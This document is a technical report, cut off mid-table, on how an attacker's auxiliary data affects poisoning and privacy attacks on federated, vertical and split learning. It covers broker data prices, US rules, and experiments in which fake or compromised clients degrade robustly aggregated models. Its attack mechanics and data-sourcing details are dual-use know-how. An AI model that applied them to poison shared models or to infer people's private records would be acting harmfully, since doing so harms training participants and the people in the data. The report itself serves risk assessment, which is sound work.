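# How an attacker's auxiliary data affects the strength and cost of attacks on collaborative model training

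## Collaborative training, the attacks on it, and the role of auxiliary data

Collaborative model training is a group of machine-learning methods where several parties train one model without pooling their data. The parties may be a handful of hospitals or banks, or the owners of millions of phones. Each keeps its own records and sends out only results computed from them, such as an updated copy of the model. This exposes the records less than copying them all to one place would, but it still allows two kinds of attack. An attacker can infer facts about the records from the messages the parties send, and any party can send a message that damages the model, since nobody else can inspect the data behind it. In both kinds of attack, attackers often use data of their own, which researchers call auxiliary data.

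### One round of federated averaging

Google researchers proposed federated learning for phones, whose owners' photos and typed messages were too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, described the standard algorithm, federated averaging. It runs in rounds. A server picks some of the participants, called clients, and sends them the current model. Each client trains that model on its own records for a few passes and returns the result. The server then averages what comes back, giving more weight to clients with more records:

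$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is the set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is its number of records, and $n$ is the total number of records across participating clients.

Suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records train a model with a single parameter. The server sends out the value 0.50, and after local training the hospitals return 0.90, 0.60 and 0.70. The server weights each value by the hospital's share of the records, which gives 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.69, and the next round starts from there. Training works the same way for real models, which have far more parameters; the smallest network that McMahan and colleagues tested had 199,210.

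Both openings appear in this toy case. The server sees that the smallest hospital returned 0.90, so it knows that this hospital's patients pull the parameter upwards. With many parameters, the returned values can reveal much more. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that if a model's inputs are simple word counts, a client's gradient (how its data would change each parameter) can show exactly which words the phone's owner typed. The smallest hospital can also damage the model, because it can return any number. If it sends −6 instead of 0.90, the average drops to 0. This requires no data, although −6 looks very odd next to 0.60 and 0.70.

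### Vertical federated learning and split learning

In federated averaging, the clients usually hold the same kind of record about different people, while in vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same people. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of WeBank, a Chinese bank that worked with an invoice agency to build risk models for its business customers. The active party holds the labels, such as which customers defaulted, and the passive parties contribute only features.

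The parties first use a cryptographic protocol to find the customers they share without revealing the rest. Then each party runs its features through its own model and sends the output to the active party. The active party combines the outputs into a prediction, compares it with the label, and sends each party the gradient for its output. No party ends up with the whole model, so they still have to cooperate on every prediction after training.

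Unlike in federated averaging, these messages concern individual records rather than a whole dataset. If the active party combines the outputs with a fixed function and the messages are unencrypted, the signs in the gradient can reveal each record's label. This attack requires no auxiliary data, and Liu and colleagues put its accuracy at up to 100%.

Split learning divides one neural network between a client and a server. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, in which the client runs the first layers on its data and sends the intermediate values to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the error and sends back a gradient. The server does most of the computation, which suits weak devices, but it also receives a transformed version of every input. In a U-shaped variant, the client also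 runs the last layers, so predictions and labels stay with the client, but it still sends intermediate values to the server.

### What each party can see and change

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) classifies attackers by their position in the system. A client sees the model in every round it joins and can send back any update, but it does not normally see other clients' updates. The server sees all clients' updates in every round, unless cryptography hides them, and can alter the model it sends out. An outsider sees only the finished model and cannot affect training. Some outsiders can only submit inputs and read the outputs (black-box access), while one who has fully broken into a device that stores the model can also read the model's parameters (white-box access).

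In vertical and split learning, what each party sees is less symmetrical. The active party or the server sees intermediate values for each record, and the other side sees gradients.

Attackers, whether clients or servers, also differ in whether they follow the protocol and how often they take part. An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol and studies what it receives, whereas a malicious one breaks the protocol. A single client may take part once or never in a population of hundreds of millions of phones, but may take part in every round in a federation of a few hospitals.

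### Two families of attack

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, treats poisoning and privacy attacks as separate classes. Poisoning corrupts the model. Privacy attacks, or inference attacks, extract information about the training data. Auxiliary data has a different job in each variety:

| Attack | What the attacker wants | What auxiliary data is for |
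|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | A model that performs worse in general | Estimating what honest updates look like, so that a harmful one does not stand out |
| Targeted poisoning | Wrong answers on chosen inputs | Supplying those inputs, with wrong labels, for the model to learn |
| Backdoor | A wrong answer whenever a trigger is present | Supplying examples to carry the trigger, and ordinary ones that keep the model's other behaviour intact |
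| Membership inference | Whether a known record was in the training data | Showing how models respond to records inside and outside their training data |
| Attribute inference | A missing field in a known person's record | Supplying the known fields, and complete records that show how the fields relate |
| Property inference | A fact about a whole dataset, such as its share of women | Building example datasets with and without the property |
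| Label inference | The labels that another party holds | Linking the attacker's part of the model to the labels through a few labelled records |
| Reconstruction | The training records themselves | Learning what plausible records look like, or how to turn updates back into records |

The distinction between targeted poisoning and backdoors is blurry, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* uses the two terms interchangeably. Its example is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. The attacker can make the error depend on a small visual mark, which someone must add to the picture, or on the car being green, which requires no change to the picture.

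Sources differ on which attacks *require* auxiliary data. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) marked auxiliary knowledge as a requirement for every type of attack it listed except the reconstruction of training inputs and labels. However, *Learning to Invert* (2022) later trained a reconstruction model on auxiliary data and found that its performance depended on the amount and quality of that data. Liu and colleagues also tabulated 21 inference attacks on vertical federated learning, 13 of which have no auxiliary requirement. It is more useful to ask how much an attack improves when the attacker gets more data than whether it requires any. A data level is a stated amount and quality of data, such as 50 labelled records from the same population, and the marginal gain is the extra success from moving up one level.

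### What counts as auxiliary data

Auxiliary data is any data that an attacker uses to prepare or improve an attack, beyond what they see through the training protocol. It may be free to download or expensive to obtain. It includes the records on a compromised client, which is a genuine participant that the attacker has taken over. A fake client, which the attacker creates, comes with no auxiliary data. A generative model that somebody else trained on similar records is auxiliary data in condensed form.

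Papers make quite different assumptions about the quality of the attacker's auxiliary data. *URVFL* (2024), which describes an attack on vertical federated learning, assumes complete, labelled records that follow a similar distribution to the training data but do not overlap with it. *BadFU* (2025), which describes a backdoor attack, assumes a malicious client with its own local data and a small extra set that covers every label but need not resemble the training data. For split learning, Shabbir and colleagues report that similar data is enough for several attacks. Any difference between the populations behind the auxiliary data and the training data is a distribution shift. Even real training data, such as the photos on one phone, can differ in this way from the full training set because, as McMahan and colleagues stressed, no single user's data is representative of everyone's.

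Besides auxiliary data, an attacker's resources are protocol access (what the attacker can see and change), computing power, and the number of participants under the attacker's control. Published threat models tend to combine these resources or leave out data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists the attacker's capabilities as the attack route, view of the model, collusion, frequency of participation and ability to adapt. The list omits data, though it is not presented as complete. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, describe an attacker's capacity as the level of collusion and, for some attacks, computing resources. The survey by Liu and colleagues does include labelled data in its column of "auxiliary requirements", but the same column includes a corrupted coordinator, which is a form of access.

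An attacker can substitute one resource for another. *GUIDE* (2025) studies reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server that has a surrogate dataset resembling the victim's data. *No More Guessing* (2026) gives the server no dataset, only the known bounds of the input features, but lets it tamper with the model's parameters before sending them out. Comparing the two would reveal little about the value of data, because the servers also differ in their control over the model.

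When an attacker has several resources, it can be hard to tell how much each one contributed to the attack. In 2025 NIST invited teams to attack federated models that predict the seed-coat colour of soybeans from 125,767 gene variants. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry with the best overall result in the membership track. The attacker was the server. For each of four clients, it had between 23 and 95 records that might have been in the training data and between 20 and 83 that were not. It could also query each client's model and knew the training settings, and one client colluded with it by revealing which records were its own. The attack used this information to learn how to interpret the other three clients' models. The result supports the claim that an attacker with fewer than 200 records per client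 and a colluding participant is dangerous to heavily overfitted models. It doesn't show how well the attacker could have done with the records but without the colluder.

A cleaner experiment varies one factor at a time. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) always lets the attacker submit any correctly formatted value and varies only what the attacker knows: the honest clients' reports, just the number of honest clients, or neither. Measuring the marginal gain from auxiliary data likewise requires changing only that data and holding everything else fixed. Inference attacks also need a model-free baseline, which measures what the attacker could infer from the auxiliary data alone, without the trained model or its updates. For example, if an attacker can guess someone's diagnosis from age and postcode, a correct guess does not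 show that the model revealed it.

### Measuring success

Researchers usually measure untargeted poisoning by the drop in the model's test accuracy, and targeted poisoning and backdoors by the share of chosen or triggered inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants. They score reconstructions by their distance from the true record, for example the mean squared error.

The choice of measure has caused more trouble for membership inference than for any other attack. Many papers report average accuracy on a test set of half members and half non-members, where random guessing scores 50%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed the problem with two hypothetical attacks. Attack A determines membership with certainty for 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for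 any given person. Both are 50.05% accurate, but A completely exposes some people, while B is practically useless.

Real attacks show the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues ran a simple attack on an image classifier they had trained centrally, calling a record a member when the model's error on it was low. The attack was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images with the lowest error, which it rated most likely to be members. It was much better at recognising non-members.

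They therefore recommended judging attacks by their true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The evaluator makes the attack stricter until it wrongly labels only, say, 0.1% of non-members as members, and then measures the share of real members it still identifies. Random guessing would score 0.1%, while the low-error attack scored 0%.

This measure does not depend on how common members are, which helps when comparing attacks, but a risk assessor also needs to know an attack's precision (the share of its accusations that are right), which does. Suppose an attack finds 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it makes 50 correct accusations and one false one. Among 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members, it makes 50 correct accusations and 99 false ones, so about two in three are wrong. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack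 Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tested the stronger attack that Carlini and colleagues had proposed, and found that its precision fell in this way for models that generalise well. The records that the attack flagged at very low false-positive rates also varied from run to run. Small tests cannot measure performance at such low rates. The NIST exercise scored attacks on 73 records, so a single false accusation meant a false-positive rate above 1%.

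### Differential privacy, secure aggregation and robust aggregation

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the results of training, usually by means of random noise. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit and any set of outputs $S$,

$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta$$

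The unit can be one record or, for a stronger guarantee, everything one client holds. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ mean more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the presence of one unit can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 10$, labelled high privacy in the NIST exercise, the factor is about 22,000. The bound is the same however much auxiliary data the attacker has, because the inequality does not depend on what the attacker knows.

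Secure aggregation is cryptography that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. In the hospital example, each hospital would multiply its value by its record count and submit the result (90, 180 and 420), and the server would learn only the total, 690. It could still divide by the 1,000 total records to get 0.69, but it would not know which hospital raised the parameter. The sum may still leak information, and basic secure aggregation does not check whether the inputs are sensible.

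Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a method less sensitive to outliers, such as the median, the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, or Krum, which picks an update that lies close to many others. If the smallest hospital sends −6, the plain median of the three values is 0.60 instead of the 0.70 that honest values would have produced. The attack still shifts the result, but the hospital can no longer set it at will. Such rules generally have to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server, so using both requires additional techniques.

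## Which data an attacker could obtain, and what it costs

### Describing auxiliary data

Because the number of auxiliary records is a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is, an assessor also needs to know how far the records differ from the training data, whether they carry labels, which classes they cover, whether the attacker knows which of them were used in training, and whether any belong to the people the attacker is targeting.

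Distribution shift can be large even between datasets with similar descriptions. Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, bought data from three sellers on Americans shopping for health insurance. The median age was 28.5 in one seller's records and 54 in another's. An attacker trying to imitate an insurer's customers would get quite different results depending on which seller they used.

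An attacker's records may carry the label that the shared model predicts but lack the property that the attacker wants to infer, as with photos that have people's names but not their ages. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, inferred properties of other participants' data. Their attack needs auxiliary records correctly labelled with the property, such as photos labelled with people's ages. If the attacker also tampers with training to strengthen the leak, the photos need labels for the model's main task as well, such as people's identities.

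An attacker whose data comes from a few participants may have few or no examples of some classes. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) split a standard ten-class collection of small images unevenly among 1,000 simulated clients. The first client had no images for three classes and only one image of an airplane. The first three clients together had six airplane images and still lacked one class.

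Knowing which records were used in training matters mainly for membership inference. A participant knows that its own records were used. Records created after training ended could not have been used, although they may differ from older ones. For most other data, the attacker can only guess whether it was used.

Only some attacks require data linked to named targets. To find out whether a particular patient was in the training data, an attacker needs that patient's record, and even 10,000 other people's records can't replace it. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model doesn't need to know whose records they have.

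### Why 100 records can be worth more than 100,000

Suppose several hospitals train a model to predict which heart-failure patients will return within a month. An attacker has one patient's record and wants to know whether the hospitals trained on it. A simple test is to check whether the model's error on that record is unusually low. To do this, the attacker needs to know the typical error for heart-failure patients who were not in the training data. Say this error averages 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.50.

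If the attacker has 100 labelled records of such patients, their estimate of the average will typically be off by about 0.50/√100 = 0.05. Suppose the attacker instead has 100,000 records of general hospital patients, for whom the model's average error is higher, at 0.90. The estimate is then very precise but wrong by 0.30. A heart-failure patient with an ordinary error of 0.60 now looks like a member, so the attacker will mistake many people who were not in the training data for members.

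In general, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $b$ is the difference between the two populations' averages, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of records. Adding records shrinks only the second term. In the example, the total is 0.0025 for the 100 matched records and 0.09 for the 100,000 others, which is 36 times as large. The bigger dataset would win only if $b$ were below about 0.05. If it had no labels, it would be useless for this test, because the attacker cannot calculate the model's error without the right answer.

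These numbers are invented, and the ranking can reverse for other attacks. For example, 100 photos are very few for training a generative model of faces, but it can learn a lot about what faces look like from 100,000 photos of strangers.

### Six sources, roughly from cheapest to most expensive

A participant can use its own records without collecting anything. In ordinary federated learning, these have the right format and labels, and the participant knows they were in training. However, they don't show how the other participants' data differs, and they may lack whole classes. They also include no known non-members unless the participant keeps some records out of training. In vertical federated learning, a passive party has features for the people in the training set but no labels. A server or an outsider may have no records of its own.

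Public datasets are also free, but the attacker has to find one that fits. *GUIDE* uses a surrogate dataset that need not overlap with the victim's data, and notes that suitable public datasets exist for several tasks. This is plausible for faces and everyday objects, but Mozaffari and colleagues point out that representative public data may not be available for proprietary applications. A public dataset also doesn't reveal who was in the private training data, and is unlikely to include a particular target.

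An attacker can also download a pre-trained generative model, whose weights carry information from its training data. Some papers on reconstruction use such a model without listing a dataset among the attacker's resources. *GUIDE* notes that these papers still implicitly assume one. An assessor should therefore describe the model by its training data, and write "unknown" if the developer has not disclosed it. These models don't supply facts about real people. A generator can produce a plausible chest X-ray, but the attacker cannot easily tell which details came from the victim and which from the generator.

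Attackers can also make synthetic records in any quantity, but these contain no information beyond what was in the data and models used to make them. Mozaffari and colleagues trained a generator separately for each class on the compromised clients' images. With only one airplane image to train on, the generator memorised it and reproduced it with random variations. It made better airplanes from six or ten images, and it could make nothing for classes missing from the clients' data. Their method called for five images per class for each fake client, so 100 fake clients would share 500 airplanes, all derived from one original. When setting a data level, those 500 images are much closer to one record than to 500. The attacker could fill the missing classes with a general-purpose image generator, but this would introduce some distribution shift.

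Data brokers, companies that sell information about people who are not their customers, are the most obvious commercial source of records on named people. They offer names, contact details, ages, incomes and sometimes health conditions. Their lists don't show who was in a model's training data, and a marketing category such as "diabetic" is not a clinician's diagnosis. Bertoli calls the attacker's data in the NIST exercise realistic because similar data could be bought from brokers. None of the price studies below obtained genomic records, however, so an assessor should check whether brokers sell the type of data in question.

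The last source is data taken from a compromised client. These records are genuine and have the right format and labels, and the attacker knows which were used in training. They reveal little about the other participants, and they include a particular target only if that person's data was on the compromised client. The cost varies greatly between clients. Mozaffari and colleagues assume, without measuring, that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 has the target application, so each device with real data costs about $100. A hospital would be much harder to break into but would yield far more data. Since $100 is less than the minimum order at some brokers, the order of sources given here will not hold for every system.

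### What data brokers charge

The best evidence on prices comes from three US studies. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman, Barton and colleagues bought lists of named service members, veterans and their relatives. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (2023), Kim asked 37 brokers for mental-health data and collected price quotes but bought nothing. Vekaria and colleagues bought 396 insurance "leads", the details people enter in online forms to get a quote.

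| Study | Records | Price per record |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman and colleagues, 2023, paid | 4,951 to 15,000 named people per order | $0.12 to $0.32 |
| Sherman and colleagues, 2023, advertised | Much larger orders of the same kind | As little as $0.01 |
| Kim, 2023, quoted | 10,000 mental-health records | $0.20 |
| Kim, 2023, quoted | 435,780 mental-health records | $0.06 |
| Vekaria and colleagues, 2026, listed | Insurance leads from three days to a year old | At most $0.40 to $2, depending on age |
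| Vekaria and colleagues, 2026, listed | Fresh insurance leads | $4 to $55 |

A record costs on the order of cents in very large lists, tens of cents in lists of several thousand, and dollars or tens of dollars if it is fresh. The 2026 prices are for fresh leads, whose buyers pay to reach someone who is shopping for insurance right now. This is worth little to most attackers on a model, and the prices don't show that personal data in general has become more expensive.

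Adding health details raised the price only slightly. Sherman and colleagues paid one broker $0.20 per person for contact details, and about $0.22 per person for contact details plus 15 checkboxes for health conditions. The second order was three times as large, so a volume discount may hide part of the difference. It cost about $3,300 for the names and supposed health conditions of 15,000 people.

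Checks on buyers were weak in both purchase studies. In 2023, one broker told Sherman and colleagues that it would have to verify their identity unless they paid by wire, but two others refused to sell to them because they were not a verified company. In the newer study, none of the three sellers checked whether the buyers were a legitimate business or how they would use the data. An assessor should probably assume that a determined buyer can find a seller.

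The data a buyer receives may be much worse than the seller's description. Vekaria and colleagues bought 304 leads from two sellers whose records had fields for medical conditions, but all of these fields were empty. One seller gave the same height and weight for about 80% of people, and another gave the same height and weight for all 200 people and listed everyone as married. An attacker can't use identical weights to learn how weight relates to illness. Some of Kim's quotes were also for aggregated data, and it was often unclear whether a buyer would receive records of individuals.

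Records about a named target can also be wrong. In *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025), 25 people checked the records that commercial removal services had found about them at data brokers. They marked only 41.1% as correct and were unsure about some of the rest. The sample is small, and the removal services may have matched some people to the wrong records, but a buyer who searches by name could make the same mistakes.

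Buying from a second broker may not fix these problems. Brokers often sell data to each other, and *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) found that two large suppliers of US property records shared many of their gaps. Among the sales that could not be matched to either supplier's data, 97% of those missing from the first supplier's files were also missing from the second's. If gaps in health or consumer data overlap in the same way, a second purchase will help an attacker less than the number of extra records suggests.

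### The parts of the cost

The price per record is often a minor part of the total. A rough formula for the money an attacker spends per system attacked is

$$\frac{F + n\,(p + \ell)}{m} + c$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost, $n$ the number of records, $p$ the price of each, $\ell$ the cost of labelling each, $m$ the number of systems on which the attacker can reuse the data, and $c$ the computing cost for each system.

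Suppose an attacker buys 10,000 records at $0.20 each, for $2,000, and needs a specialist to label them. A specialist who charges $60 an hour and labels 30 records an hour adds $2 per record, for a total of $22,000. Labelling only 500 records would reduce the total to $3,000. If the full labelled set works against ten federations that serve similar populations, it costs $2,200 per federation. The labelling rates are invented, but the example shows why an assessor should ask early whether the data comes with usable labels. A participant that already has labelled records avoids most of this cost.

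Fixed costs can exclude small buyers. One broker quoted Kim a minimum order of $2,000, and others offered annual licences from $15,000 to more than $100,000. Someone who needs only 100 records might therefore pay $20 or more for each. Nearly the whole cost of data from a compromised client is fixed, because an attacker who is already inside a hospital's systems can copy 10,000 records for little more than the cost of copying 100.

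The computation an attacker needs ranges from almost none, for looking up a name, to enough to train a generative model or many shadow models. Having to repeat this computation limits reuse. GUIDE's attacker trains a model to clean up the noisy images that one particular attack produces against one particular shared model. The attacker could use the same photos against other systems, but would have to repeat the training. Contracts may limit reuse too. Some of the brokers in Kim's study allowed a single use of the data, or use for one year, though an attacker may ignore those terms.

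Time matters most for attackers who want to influence training, because they need their data before training ends. An attacker with a copy of the finished model can keep collecting data for years. Buying data can be very quick. Vekaria and colleagues bought the record of one of their own test profiles for $4 while filling in the seller's form.

Legal risk is the hardest cost to estimate in dollars, and it depends on who the attacker is. A hospital that misuses its own patients' records risks its licence and reputation, and a company that lies to a data broker risks a lawsuit. Breaking into someone else's systems is a crime nearly everywhere, but the law may do little to deter a criminal group or an intelligence service abroad. A single dollar figure would be misleading, so an assessor should record the legal risk separately for each type of attacker.

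### How rules in 2025 and 2026 change supply

The US rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect on 8 April 2025, restricts giving foreign adversaries access to Americans' sensitive data. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries concerned as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. Lenient enforcement ended on 8 July 2025, and violators now face civil and criminal penalties, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Enforcement Under the National Security Division's Data Security Program*. The rule was still in force in 2026. The Justice Department's *Data Security* page lists it among current resources, and Healthcare Law Insights (2026) advised healthcare organisations on its thresholds in March.

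Those thresholds limit its relevance to attacks on collaborative training. The law firm Jackson Lewis sets them out. Over 12 months, the rule applies to data on more than:

- 100 people for human genomic data
- 1,000 people for biometric identifiers, or 1,000 devices for precise location
- 10,000 people for health or financial data
- 100,000 people for personal identifiers

A purchase of 5,000 health records, or of the 100 in the heart-failure example, falls below the rule's threshold. It may still be illegal under PADFA, a separate US law on data sales to foreign adversaries. Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) compares the two. Neither the rule nor PADFA targets ordinary sales to buyers inside the United States. The rule should make very large datasets harder for attackers linked to the six countries to obtain, and it probably changes little for anyone else.

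California has tried to reduce the supply of personal data from data brokers. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) lets residents send one deletion request to every registered broker, and brokers had to start processing these requests on 1 August 2026. According to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, over 550,000 people had signed up by the beginning of October. For 99% of them, at least one broker had deleted data, and for 70%, at least 100 of the more than 650 registered brokers had done so.

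So far, deletion through DROP hardly affects an attacker who wants a sample of the population. About 1.4% of California's roughly 39 million residents have signed up, and removing them would change a broker's data only slightly. Deletion matters more when the target is a named person who has signed up. Even then, brokers may keep exempt information, such as data from public records, and DROP cannot delete copies that buyers already have.

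It is also too early to know how thoroughly brokers comply, because the deletion figures come from their own reports and independent audits start only in 2028. Their record was poor in 2025, before they had to honour DROP requests. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) found that only 9% of 522 registered brokers fully met their duty to report on the requests they received, and that 43% of a sample of 250 made it impossible for people to exercise all their privacy rights. DROP removes some of these obstacles, because people no longer have to use each broker's own form to request deletion.

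Assessors can use California's broker registry to see what data is on the market. Brokers must state, among other things, whether they collect biometric data, precise location or reproductive health data, and whether they have sold data to foreign actors or developers of generative AI in the past year. But the regulator, CalPrivacy, warned in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) that it had seen false entries, which carry a fine of $200 a day.

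The prices and rules above are all American. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that the European Union's main data-protection law does not treat brokers as a separate category, and that authorities there have mostly acted case by case. An assessor in the EU would need local evidence on price and supply.

### A table of data levels

The table below ranges from no data to complete records of the target individuals. The assessor fills in the last two columns for a particular system and type of attacker. For the heart-failure model and a dishonest hospital employee, the entries for a small matched set might be "100 labelled patients, none under 40" and "no purchase cost, one week, dismissal and prosecution if caught". An attacker may have the data at one level without having the data at the levels before it. For example, a target's relative may have most of that person's medical history and no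 data on any other patient.

| Data level | Likely sources | What is usually missing | Available here: number, labels, classes covered | Cost, time and legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | None needed | Everything except what the protocol shows | | |
| Loosely related records without labels | Public datasets, general generative models | Labels, a close match, known membership, targets | | |
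| Loosely related records with labels for every class | Public datasets for a similar task, purchased lists plus labelling | A close match, known membership, targets | | |
| Up to 100 labelled records from the same population | A small participant's own data, a compromised device | Rare classes, other participants' data | | |
| Thousands of labelled records from the same population | A large participant's own data, a compromised institution | Other participants' data, most targets | | |
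| Matched records whose membership the attacker knows | A participant's own training records, plus records it kept out of training | Membership of other participants' records | | |
| Partial records of the target individuals | Data brokers, public records, acquaintances | The sensitive field, accuracy, known membership | | |
| Complete records of the target individuals | The target's own hospital, bank or employer, or a breach of one | Whether the model's owners trained on them | | |

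## Untargeted poisoning: what genuine data adds to control of participants

An attacker who wants to make a shared model worse in general must control at least one participant, because only participants send updates, but doesn't need data. If the server takes a plain average, a single client can wreck the model in any round it joins by sending enormous numbers, and knowing what honest updates look like adds little. Data becomes valuable when the server uses a robust aggregation rule, because a harmful update then has to stay close to the honest ones or at least push the model in a well-chosen direction. In most experiments so far, the records of a few genuine clients provided much of that value, and attackers did more damage by spending extra money on participants instead of data. These experiments all used simulated federations and benchmark datasets, not deployed systems.

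### What the attacker has to estimate

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. If $u_{k,j}$ is the change that client $k$ proposes to parameter $j$, the server applies the change

$$\bar{u}_j = \operatorname{median}(u_{1,j}, u_{2,j}, \dots, u_{n,j})$$

Suppose eight honest clients propose changes of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.20 to one parameter, so the median is 0.11. An attacker with two more clients can lower the median to 0.09 by sending two values below all the others, or raise it to 0.13 by sending two values above them. Low values of 0.01 and −1,000 have the same effect, because the median depends only on the order. The direction matters, though, because if raising this parameter improves the model, low values slow training down and high values may speed it up.

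The attacker therefore needs to know which way the honest clients' updates would move each of perhaps hundreds of thousands of parameters. The attacker can estimate this by training the current model on genuine data, as an honest client would, and looking at how each parameter changes. The spread of the honest values also matters, because it limits the damage. If the eight values were ten times as far apart, the same two clients could shift the median ten times as far.

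Under Multi-Krum, the attacker has to estimate the spread of honest updates as well as the direction. This rule repeatedly picks the update that lies closest to its neighbours, then averages its picks. If most honest updates lie at a distance of about 1 from their average, Multi-Krum will probably exclude a harmful update at a distance of 5, while one at 0.1 will get through but do little damage. An attacker who knows the spread can place a harmful update almost as far out as Multi-Krum will accept.

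Norm bounding doesn't compare updates with each other. It shortens any update that is longer than a threshold $\tau$, and the server then averages the results:

$$\tilde{u}_k = u_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_k \rVert_2}\right)$$

Here $\lVert u_k \rVert_2$ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. With $\tau = 0.5$, an update of length 5 shrinks to length 0.5, and an honest update of length 0.3 is unchanged. The attacker can always use the full length of 0.5 without knowing anything about the honest clients, so data helps only in choosing the direction.

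### Full, partial and no knowledge of honest clients

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) distinguish two levels of knowledge about honest data. An attacker with full knowledge has every client's records, while one with partial knowledge has only those of the clients it has compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider full knowledge impractical in real systems and test only partial knowledge.

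An attacker who controls only fake clients has no genuine training data, but it still receives the current model in every round its clients join. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) showed that this can be enough to poison training. Each fake client sends an exaggerated update that points from the current model towards a useless one, such as a model with random parameters. Because the useless model stays the same, the effects of these updates add up from round to round.

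The simulations had 1,000 genuine clients. With plain averaging, 10 fake clients reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets. With the trimmed mean, 100 fake clients cut accuracy by 32% on a dataset of shopping records, and 250 cut it by 49%. Two cruder attacks without data, sending random noise and reversing the model's latest change, cut accuracy by at most 4%. Combining the trimmed mean with norm bounding did not stop the attack. On a dataset of clothing images, accuracy reached 85% without an attack but at most 68% with one, whatever the norm threshold.

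An attacker with no data can thus do serious damage if it controls enough participants. To measure what genuine data adds, researchers have to vary the attacker's data while keeping the share of malicious participants fixed.

### An experiment that varies the genuine data

Mozaffari and colleagues did this in 2024. Their main test used CIFAR-10, the ten-class image collection described earlier, and gave each of 1,000 simulated clients about 50 training images. The server picked 25 clients in each of 2,000 rounds. They compared five attackers: one with only fake clients and no data, which used Cao and Gong's method; three with data from 1, 3 and 5 compromised clients respectively; and one whose clients were all compromised.

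The three attackers in the middle gave their fake clients synthetic images generated from the genuine ones, and used these images in each round to simulate honest updates. They then averaged the simulated updates and shifted the average in a harmful direction, as far as they could without the aggregation rule cancelling the effect.

The cost estimates rest on the assumed prices mentioned earlier, $1 for a hijacked device and a 1% chance that it has the target application and real data. If an attacker wants $m$ malicious clients, of which $m'$ must have genuine data, the cost in dollars is

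$$\max(100m',\, m)$$

The attacker buys devices until $m'$ of them have data, and turns others into fake clients. An attack costs $m$ dollars with only fake clients and $100m$ dollars with only compromised clients.

With the median as the aggregation rule and 20% malicious clients, the results were as follows. Accuracy without an attack was 76.05%.

| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
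|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.78% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.29% |
| 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.71% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.49% |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.61% |

Data from a single client lowered the model's accuracy by another 19.49 percentage points, and data from the next 199 clients together lowered it by only 2.68 more. Each figure is the median of five runs. The differences between 1, 3 and 5 clients are too small to interpret, because the standard deviation in each of those cases was about 6 points.

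Random guessing among ten classes also gives 10%, so an attacker who has pushed accuracy down to 13.29% can gain at most 3.29 points more. Part of the flattening is therefore a floor effect. To see how much, we need results from further above the floor, which the tests with 10% malicious clients provide:

| Compromised clients | Assumed cost | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Norm bounding, $\tau = 0.5$ |
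|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 76.05% | 83.66% | 83.44% | 78.86% |
| 0 | $112 | 49.04% | 43.88% | 82.12% | 52.52% |
| 1 | $111 | 33.53% | 29.42% | 48.24% | 49.46% |
| 3 | $300 | 34.36% | 28.56% | 36.70% | 46.22% |
| 5 | $500 | 33.48% | 27.89% | 35.65% | 44.79% |
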